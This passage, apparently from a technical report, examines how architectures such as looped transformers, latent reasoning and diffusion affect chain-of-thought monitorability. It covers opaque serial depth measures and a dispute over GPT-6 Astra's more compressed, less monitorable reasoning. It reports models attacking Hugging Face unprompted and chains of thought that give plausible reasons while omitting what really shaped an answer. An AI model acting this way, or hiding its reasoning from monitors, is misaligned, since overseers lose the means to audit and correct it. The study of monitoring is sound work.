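Few of these studies isolate architecture's effect on safety, because models with different architectures usually differ in other ways too. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* compared models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. The three safest were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. All three use mixtures of experts, but they were also trained to reason before answering, and the study attributes their safety to the reasoning. The ranking alone can't show whether the architecture or the reasoning made them safer. It does suggest that size isn't decisive, since a 20-billion-parameter model was among the safest.

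The effect of model size is easier to isolate within one family. Bosco and Srinivasan tested a harm probe on five Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. The probe detected the signal at every size, with scores from 0.89 to 0.99.

Training is also easier to isolate, because developers can train the same network twice. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models that differ only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse unsafe requests, and the other to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The paper reports similar patterns in two OpenAI products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, data and general ability. This is some evidence that the effect of the training persists when the architecture changes, but it doesn't measure what the new architecture contributed. The results for LLaDA and Dream also suggest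 that training is important, since each model's rate of unsafe answers fell by more than 60 percentage points with no change of architecture.

A fair comparison of architectures must hold everything else fixed. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) did this for capability by matching dense and mixture-of-experts models on total parameters, computing power and data. A safety version would give both models the same safety training and then the same tests. Researchers would also have to define "the same" training, because the *SEAL* results show that the effect of a given budget can depend on which experts it goes to.

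*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* describes a way to convert a trained mixture-of-experts model into a dense one, but the method relies on distillation, which may itself weaken safety. If the dense version turned out less safe, researchers would not know whether the architecture or the conversion was responsible, even though the two versions share a history.

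## How much reasoning a network can do without writing it down

Experiments rarely isolate the effect of architecture, but researchers can calculate how it affects the amount of reasoning a network has to write down, without training anything. That amount matters for the requirement that people can follow a model's reasoning, for example so that an auditor can find out why an office agent paid an invoice. The requirement can be stated without naming an architecture, but some networks have to write down much of their reasoning, while others could do nearly all of it in numbers that nobody can read.

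### Why a transformer has to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) argues that if a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than fits into one pass through a transformer's layers, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and use them as working memory. A transformer produces text one token at a time. For each token, information moves up through the layers, which can also draw on what the network computed for earlier tokens. Information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text, when the last layer's output determines a token and the first layer reads that token on the next pass.

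People can usually read these results because models first learn to predict human writing and so tend to use words as people do. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. Only the first part follows from the architecture, since whether people can understand the chain of thought depends on training.

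Models also write down reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to reason in text from the necessity of doing so, because training might remove the propensity but can't remove the limit on the length of a forward pass. They add that some relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, even on hard tasks, and that nobody knows whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

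Other designs reduce the need to write reasoning down. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first layers turn text into internal numbers, a core block processes those numbers repeatedly, and its last layers turn the result into the next token. The network has eight layers, but 32 passes through the core make its computation as deep as that of a 132-layer network. The model can make more passes without writing more text. On a test of easy science questions, its accuracy rose from 49% with the fewest passes reported to 70% with the most, although the final increase in passes added less than half a percentage point.

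Latent-reasoning designs go further. Meta's COCONUT feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back into the first layer, where an ordinary model would first turn them into a word. It can repeat this many times before it writes anything. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not have to put any of their reasoning into words.

### Counting the steps between readable points

Engineers have no exact definition of a layer, so counting layers is not a precise way to compare these designs. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) therefore borrow a measure from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply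 a function such as ReLU to one number. Gates that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output.

Different circuits can compute the same function f, and the definition uses the shallowest:

Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits that compute f, of the length of the longest path

The circuit's size must grow no faster than a fixed power of the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, a long calculation could count as shallow because a circuit could look up the answer in an enormous table.

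The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. For each readable point u, let f_u be the function that computes u from earlier readable points. Then

opaque serial depth = the maximum, over readable points u, of Depth(f_u)

A model that writes a million readable tokens can do a very long calculation and still have a low opaque serial depth, because the count restarts at each readable token.

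Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units, and one output:

| Part of the network | Operations on the longest path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | One multiplication, one ReLU | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | One multiplication, two rounds of addition, one ReLU | 4 |
| Output | One multiplication, two rounds of addition | 3 |

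Adding four numbers takes two rounds because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The figure of 9 is only an upper bound. The true minimum is 1, because the whole network turns one number into another by a rule made of straight-line pieces, and the definition allows any such rule as a single gate. A language model has far too many inputs for this shortcut, but the example shows how far an upper bound can be from the true minimum.

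The same bookkeeping works for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest, with about 1 billion parameters, has 22 layers that look back over at most 512 tokens, each with a depth of 169. Four further layers look back over the whole text, and each has a depth of 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Converting tokens to numbers and back adds 48. The bound is therefore

22 × 169 + 4 × (151 + 2 log₂ T) + 48 = 4,370 + 8 log₂ T

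which comes to 4,490 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model has a bound of 11,662, so 27 times as many parameters come with only 2.6 times the depth.

Calculating these bounds by hand can take hours for a new architecture. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds from the network's design, without its trained weights. For Gemma 3, the program's bounds are about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand.

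They used the program to compare dense and mixture-of-experts networks. A mixture-of-experts network with 11 billion active parameters had a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably lowers depth. However, the comparison is confounded by the number of layers, which is 28 in the first network and 48 in the second. They also calculated the first bound for 512 tokens and the second for 128,000, though length affects the bound much less than the number of layers does.

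### How depth grows in different designs

The definition also shows how depth changes as developers enlarge a model. In the formulas below, which omit constant factors, L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, and T is the length of the text.

| Design | What people can read | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Every token | L (log T + log D) |
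| Recurrent network | Every token | (L + T) log D |
| Latent reasoning with K unreadable steps | Only the prompt and the answer | L K (log T + log D) |
| Text diffusion | Every intermediate draft | The depth of one revision, however many there are |
| Model with unreadable memory kept between conversations | Only the prompts and answers | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

For L = 60, D = 8,192 and T = 131,072, the first formula gives 60 × (17 + 13) = 1,800. The recurrent formula gives about 1.7 million, because a hidden state can carry a calculation that no one can read through every token. With 1,000 latent steps, the third formula gives 1.8 million. Because the formulas omit constants, only the large differences between these results are meaningful.

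These formulas describe the obvious way to run each network, but another circuit that does the same computation may be shallower. For example, the recurrent model Mamba normally updates its hidden state token by token, but an equivalent calculation can handle the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Two recurrent networks that look similar in a diagram can differ greatly in depth, depending on whether an equivalent parallel calculation exists.

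Looping a transformer so that it repeats a whole pass k times normally multiplies its depth by k. But Geiping and colleagues describe a variant that saves memory by letting early passes for one token use stored results from late passes for previous tokens. Information can then move from later computation back to earlier computation without going through the text, so depth grows with the length of the text. A developer who reported only the number of loops would leave out this growth.

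### Deciding what counts as readable

All of these figures depend on which points people mark as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that no precise definition settles this. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point. They also suggest considering how the network was trained, because a point is more likely to be readable if developers trained the network to imitate human writing there and gave it few other incentives.

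Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a rule. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and call their measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point counts as readable if it meets these conditions:

- The model began, through pretraining, by producing material there that people can understand. Code and images count as well as prose.
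- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or raw internal numbers.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a different type of data, such as a code for its internal state.

The rule also excludes points that training adjusts slightly, as continuous quantities, to make them more useful to later layers. These small adjustments may not correspond to any change of meaning that a person would recognise.

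The two definitions agree on most designs but not on all:

| What passes from one step to the next | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning after reinforcement learning | Probably readable now, but much more of this training could change that | Readable, even if it becomes garbled |
| Drafts made only of words, in a diffusion model | Readable | Readable |
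| A weighted mixture of several possible words | Readable | Not readable |
| Internal numbers in latent reasoning | Depends on the training | Not readable |

Sheffield and colleagues also use different gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may contain at most 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, d numbers per token and a text of S tokens, they give the approximation

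NLS depth ≈ L (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Most of this comes from sums. Each layer includes three sums over d numbers and one over 4d numbers, which together take 4 log₂ d + 2 rounds. Comparing tokens takes a sum over about 128 numbers, or 7 rounds, and combining information from the whole text takes log₂ S. Other operations add 8, and 2 + 7 + 8 = 17.

For a model with L = 60, d = 8,192 and S = 131,072, the two logarithms are 13 and 17, so

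60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160

Doubling the width d adds 240 to the depth of 5,160, and doubling the length of the text adds 60. Doubling the number of layers, or running all 60 layers twice, doubles the depth to 10,320. If the model takes 1,000 latent steps before it writes a word, the depth is 5,160,000.

Looping a whole network twice doubles its depth immediately, while ordinary scaling would take years to do so. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth in open models has grown roughly as the fourth root of active parameters. If developers increase active parameters with the square root of training compute, as a well-known scaling law recommends, depth grows as the eighth root of compute. Compute for leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth would grow by a factor of 5^(1/8) ≈ 1.22 a year and double in three to four years.

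The absolute numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how they were calculated. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,954, less than half of the earlier 4,490, because they allow more powerful gates and search more thoroughly for shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore suggests that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, using the same method to calculate both. Outside evaluators could check the figure by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.

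### One diffusion model, two answers

DiffusionGemma, a Google model based on Gemma 4, shows how much can depend on the choice of readable points. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens, which people can read, and a list of numbers for each position, which they can't. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated its opaque serial depth both ways:

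| Model | Upper bound on depth | Multiple of Gemma 4's |
|---|---|---|
| The corresponding Gemma 4 model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the information between steps is readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if it is not | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The last row is for a run of all 48 steps. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the multiple roughly 7 to 10.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the lists of numbers are readable. Each list is a mixture of token representations, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token. When they restricted the mixture to the eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. So it doesn't seem to need any other information the numbers could carry.

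They also examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the first steps, matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position, so the tokens were mostly guesses about the final text. The eight-token version was harder to interpret because, late in the process, the model often gave one word a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary.

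In another test, an automated monitor read each model's reasoning and answers and tried to infer facts such as whether the researchers had altered the prompt. It did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. This is reassuring about DiffusionGemma as people use it, but less so about diffusion in general, because the model wrote many of its answers in several blocks, and its reasoning passes from one block to the next as ordinary text.

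Readable drafts also don't always explain how a model reached its answer. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence and replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and only then replaced it. Anyone who read only the finished text would miss a step the answer depended on. In another case, the model wrote 9 as the answer to a counting problem, filled in its reasoning, and then changed the 9 to 8.

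Under the rule that Sheffield and colleagues propose, DiffusionGemma has high depth whatever these tests show, because its developers never tied the extra numbers to human language. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that tools for interpreting internal numbers can fully replace a written chain of thought, especially as models grow. Engels and colleagues agree that their own result might not hold for a model trained differently. The larger figure is the depth that the architecture allows, while the smaller one depends on evidence about a particular trained model. A company deciding what to build has only the larger figure, since nobody can run the tests until the model exists.

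### What kind of specification this is

A limit on opaque serial depth could apply to any network. For example, the rule "no more than twice the depth of a named open model" doesn't mention transformers, loops or diffusion. Similarly, a leakage contract describes what a processor may reveal without describing its circuits.

The definition is even more neutral about architecture than it first appears, because once people have fixed the readable points, the minimum depth depends only on the functions computed between them. If a 30-layer network and a 60-layer network compute the same function from text to next token, they have the same minimum depth, apart from the effect of the limit on circuit size. In practice, though, nobody can calculate that minimum, so engineers derive a bound from each network's layout, and the two networks would get different bounds.

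Which points count as readable also depends on how the network was trained. Two networks with the same layout can get different scores if one developer trained the tokens to carry words and the other trained them to encode internal states. The definition of depth is therefore neutral, but applying it requires facts about architecture and training.

Measuring depth also requires deciding what counts as part of the system. Sheffield and colleagues include all the AI models that work together on a task, but not the people and ordinary computers those models interact with. If the models communicate in text, the depth of the group is that of a single pass. If they exchange internal numbers, the longest chain of such exchanges determines the depth. Updating a model's weights between tasks doesn't add depth, but updating them repeatedly during a task does, because the weights then become an unreadable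 memory.

A thousand models running in parallel and sharing internal numbers may do far more unreadable computation than one model, yet have little more depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest tracking both depth and the total amount of computation in any part of a system whose members communicate without readable text.

### Is a bound in the thousands low enough?

Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, doubts that bounds of this size are much use. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post prompted by reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, quotes his summary of conversations with experts on circuit complexity. They say that to get much from a bound on depth, "you have to bound it *very low*", and that a bound in the hundreds is a "fake bound". The post interprets "hundreds"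 as hundreds of layers.

A task that seems to require a thousand dependent steps may need very little depth. For example, if somebody hides a ball under one of five cups and then makes 1,024 swaps, following the ball swap by swap takes 1,024 steps. But a circuit can combine the swaps in consecutive pairs, all at the same time, which leaves 512 rearrangements. Repeating this leaves 256, and after ten rounds only one remains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies whether slightly more depth lets looped transformers solve problems that a network of fixed depth cannot.

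Some problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain. If widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of reasonable size can do this in general if its depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. But such results describe how depth must grow as problems get larger, and don't establish that any particular harmful plan takes more than 5,160 operations.

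The same post describes wide disagreement over thresholds. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed that a model "primarily" relies on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Roger estimated that one pass through GPT-3 takes about 400 serial operations, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times without producing readable words and still qualify. Yet the post reports an estimate that multiplying a model's layers by only 1.3 doubles the length of the tasks it can complete without writing down its reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen those tasks about sixfold. The estimate comes from experiments with several confounding factors, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

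Sheffield and colleagues offer depth as a proxy, mainly for detecting very large changes such as a move to latent reasoning. They don't claim that a low score makes a model safe, and Irving's objection is a strong reason not to accept "the depth is below 10,000" as evidence of safety. The objection is much weaker against comparisons between models. If a new design has 1,000 times the depth of its predecessor, evidence that the old model had to write down its reasoning no longer applies to the new one.

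Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers in a loop adds hidden computation just as ordinary extra layers do. The concern is that developers may be able to raise the number of loops in a finished model, whereas extra layers make training more expensive from start to finish. A company should therefore report both the depth its model currently uses and the greatest depth at which it works well.

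### Errors in the score

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is intractable, so any published depth is an upper bound. A rule that sets a maximum depth can safely use upper bounds, because a model whose bound is under the limit must also have a true depth under it. However, a model with a loose bound may fail unfairly until somebody finds a tighter one. Upper bounds are less suitable for ranking models. The calculated bound is 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter one, but their true depths could be in the opposite order.

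Even an accurate figure can mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, has a much higher NLS depth than similar transformers. In each of its 61 layers, it twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a small table of 16 numbers, and each run adds 100 to the depth:

61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200

This is most of the model's score. But the procedure has no learned parameters and does very little computation, so it can't do sophisticated reasoning.

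Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, but argue that a company could easily justify leaving such a procedure out by disclosing how little computation it involves, and that DeepSeek could probably have used a shallower method with little drawback. If gates handled 256 bits instead of 32, the whole procedure could count as one operation, although other parts of the definition would have to change. They would also like a future version to give less weight to long paths that involve little computation.

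Such exceptions reintroduce the judgement that an exact measure was meant to reduce. Kimi-K3, another open model with unusually high depth, is a harder case. Its depth comes from a form of recurrent memory that does take part in the model's reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues consider it somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from extra layers. Errors of a factor of two or three would make a strict limit hard to enforce, but they matter little when the change is a factor of 1,000.

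### Unreadable text at the same depth

Training can also make a chain of thought less useful to a reader without changing the architecture. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can happen even when developers train only on a model's outputs. NLS depth would stay the same, because tokens still count as readable after ordinary training.

Wang, Low and colleagues' *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports OpenAI's research on how architecture and training affect monitorability. The study measured this indirectly, by testing how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought, but so did better prediction of text in pretraining. Reinforcement learning and training on text from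 other models could increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests.

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately made their measure insensitive to such changes, so that a company could know the score before paying for training. They considered requiring that the reasoning remain legible English, but decided against it, partly because developers might then train their models to produce clean-looking text, which could make the text a less accurate record of the reasoning. Another possible requirement was that a model perform equally well after somebody paraphrases its reasoning, which would suggest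 that the model relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. But nobody can check that before training either.

A company that must show that people can follow its model's reasoning therefore needs more than one type of evidence. The model's depth gives a reason to expect that hard reasoning must pass through the text, and tests on the finished model show whether people can learn anything from reading that text. Redwood Research asks companies to publish both and to let outside experts run their own tests.

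## The dispute over the design of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra brought the question of depth to public attention. The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* on 1 September, two days before the model's release. According to the article, a technique that improved Astra's performance would also leave less of its "thinking" visible. The technique was recurrent depth, which would make Astra a looped transformer.

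Ryan Greenblatt said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the AI industry (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*).

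Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

OpenAI has confirmed only part of the story. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, which implies that Astra uses it. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later. The figure of three or four loops in the forum post is its author's guess, based on Pachocki's statement about depth.

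### Three rules in one argument

Critics and defenders of OpenAI applied different rules, often without saying so. One rule is that people must remain able to monitor a model's reasoning. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, applied this rule when he told Kahn that OpenAI's choice was "potentially reckless". In July 2026, several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators had relied heavily on the models' chains of thought to work out what happened.

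This rule concerns a result and can apply to any design. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The definition doesn't mention networks or even chains of thought.

Adler's red line is most easily understood as a ban on designs that let a model reason in loops nobody can read. The industry had never written down a rule that strict. The closest thing was the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability when choosing a design. Pachocki co-wrote that paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

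Pachocki's reply relied on a third rule, that depth must stay below some bound. One way to define such a bound is with opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read.

| Rule | What it restricts | How Astra fares |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reasoning monitorable | A result | Worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests, but nobody had set a pass mark |
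| Do not use recurrence | A design | Breaks the rule, if The Information is right |
| Keep depth below a bound | A structural measure | Meets a bound of twice GPT-4's depth, if Pachocki is right |

A ban on recurrence is the easiest of these rules for an inspector to apply, but it would forbid a network that runs 32 layers twice and allow one that runs 64 different layers once. The forum post's author guesses that the looped network would be slightly easier to monitor, because repeating the same layers limits what it can compute. The ban would also not cover other designs that affect the chain of thought. Kahn mentions Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last few thousand tokens of reasoning but discards many of the tokens in between.

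A bound on depth avoids the first problem, since it treats both networks alike. But outsiders can't check whether Astra is "within a factor of two" of GPT-4's depth, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. It also isn't clear whether Pachocki was counting layers, individual operations or something else.

On the other hand, a factor of two in depth, if accurate, would be unremarkable. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling doubles depth every three to four years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a conventional model released in September 2026 might also have been about twice as deep as GPT-4.

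### What the tests found

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. In the tests, a second model acts as a monitor and answers a question about how Astra carried out a task. For example, testers may add a hint to a question and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer.

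The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour when it is present, and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. It is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, which is the same as their product:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 90% of cases and clears 80% of innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears none of the innocent cases.

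Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought, and generally scored lower when the monitor could read everything. Astra scored higher when the monitor saw only actions and final answers, but in one test this was because it was worse at hiding a violation that the testers had told it to commit.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some empty, that left out evidence the monitor needed. In three of the tests, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length. The gap remained in two other tests, where a change testers had made to the task affected Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained a plausible reason that didn't mention the change.

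The card also reports controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought, such as writing it entirely in lowercase. OpenAI considers high controllability undesirable because it makes the chain of thought less trustworthy as evidence. Longer chains are harder to control, so OpenAI compares chains of similar length. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests before the release, which the card also reports.

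| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: instructions followed, in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI: instructions followed | 48% | 93% |
| AISI: time horizon in mathematics without a chain of thought | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

An older model, GPT-5.5, followed only 1.7% of the instructions in OpenAI's test. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning is compressed and contains more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although people can generally understand it.

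The last row matters most for the argument about architecture, since it shows how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning. A time horizon measures the difficulty of the problems a model can solve by how long people need to solve them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one method. Researchers estimate how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would take to answer each question, then find the length at which the model gets half the questions right without a chain of thought. Astra's result therefore means that, without written reasoning, it can answer about half of the competition problems that take people roughly half an hour, not that it thinks silently for that long.

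The increase from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is a factor of about 8.6. AISI warns that the figure may be too high because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. An outside analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide partly because existing tests have too few long problems. Even so, the analysis finds that this ability has grown much faster than before.

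*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a less systematic test, using questions in which each step depends on the answer to the previous one. Sol did badly on all the examples, while Astra did well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The author chose the examples to be instructive, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. However, they make it less likely that contaminated mathematics problems explain the whole increase.

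None of this means that Astra can do every kind of reasoning in secret. OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal the reasoning needed for a hard task. AISI did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring, and made no claim about how well it can be monitored overall.

OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested it was better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but a model that is harder to monitor may also receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

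### Capability, training or architecture?

Astra's reasoning may be shorter because a more capable model needs to write less down, just as an accountant can do a long division mentally that a child would write out step by step. Pachocki expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, also questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought.

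OpenAI's system card partly supports this explanation. It reports that controllability has risen along with the ability to work without a chain of thought. The company is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell quickly with more post-training. But with Astra, it rose during reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. OpenAI says it is still investigating why.

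In OpenAI's study of 10 November, Pachocki and 14 co-authors used two indirect measures of monitorability. They linked the first, the ability to reason without a chain of thought, to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity before fine-tuning. They linked the second, control over the chain of thought, to reinforcement learning and to training on text from other models.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct tokens in a text of n tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

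perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because doing so generally makes a model more capable. If lower perplexity also lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning, then ordinary progress reduces monitorability even when the architecture stays the same. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity and this ability are strongly correlated, and adds that improvements in architecture can increase the effect.

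Pachocki and the other researchers call their measures imperfect, and the findings don't show how much each possible cause contributed to Astra's decline. They do show that capability and architecture are compatible explanations, since both can improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

They also limit what can be concluded from OpenAI's denial. In the system card, OpenAI rules out architecture as a cause of higher controllability, but looping would be expected to affect mainly the other measure, the ability to reason without writing. Sheffield and colleagues think the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

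Pachocki's statement about depth doesn't rule this out either, because it compares OpenAI's current models with GPT-4, while the monitorability results compare Astra with Sol. If Sol were half as deep as GPT-4 and Astra were twice as deep as GPT-4, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol.

A much smaller difference might be enough. According to the estimate in the forum post, multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles a model's time horizon without a chain of thought. The horizon in AISI's test grew by a factor of 8.6, or about 3.1 doublings, which would correspond to

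1.3^3.1 ≈ 2.3 times as many layers

This calculation is rough, because the estimate is uncertain and better pretraining must account for some of the gain. It shows that Pachocki's figure is compatible with a large effect of architecture, but it isn't evidence of one. OpenAI could provide much better evidence by training two models that differ only in whether they have loops and comparing them on the same tests.

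Training might also reverse some of the decline. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The reward doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. This improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose chains of thought had become less monitorable after other kinds of training.

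If the method works for the largest models, a rule about results would give developers credit for using it, while a ban on recurrence would not. But the method can only make a model more inclined to write down its reasoning. It doesn't restore the need to do so, which had made the chain of thought hard to avoid.

### Could OpenAI turn up the depth?

Greenblatt's main objection to Pachocki's reply was that a low depth today might be only a setting. A looped model may have a "dial" that its developer can turn up later. The forum post quotes three questions that Greenblatt wanted OpenAI to answer:

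- Could it run Astra at a much greater depth, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, and get correspondingly better performance?
- Has Astra's ability to reason without writing increased by more than the earlier trend would predict?
- Does the design make it natural to increase depth massively in a future model?

AISI's test suggests the answer to the second question is yes, although contamination may have inflated the result. The other two questions concern what OpenAI could do with the design, so no test of Astra as released can settle them.

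Research on smaller models gives some reason to think that the dial doesn't turn very far. The forum post includes a summary of this research, which its author had the AI model Claude Fable write:

| Looped model | Size (parameters) | Loops |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn, the model that Geiping and colleagues trained | 3.5 billion | 32 on average in training, up to 64 in use |
| Ouro | Not given | 4 |
| Loopie | 20 billion, of which 2 billion are active | 2 |

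In another study, ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, though a more stable version could train with up to 12. These results suggest that a few loops may currently be the most efficient choice. But the largest model in the summary is probably much smaller than Astra, and the post's author knew of no direct test at Astra's scale. Greenblatt accepted that the development would be much less concerning if the design used only a few loops and adding more brought little benefit.

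Companies have a strong commercial incentive to use looping. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Several of the experts Kahn describes worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

A depth rule would also have to account for the possibility of a dial. Suppose a company buys an office agent whose supplier promises that its depth is no more than twice that of a named open model. If the supplier doubles the number of loops in a routine update, the company's audit at purchase no longer applies. The contract would have to limit the depth of every later version or require the supplier to announce any increase.

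### Calls for a technical standard

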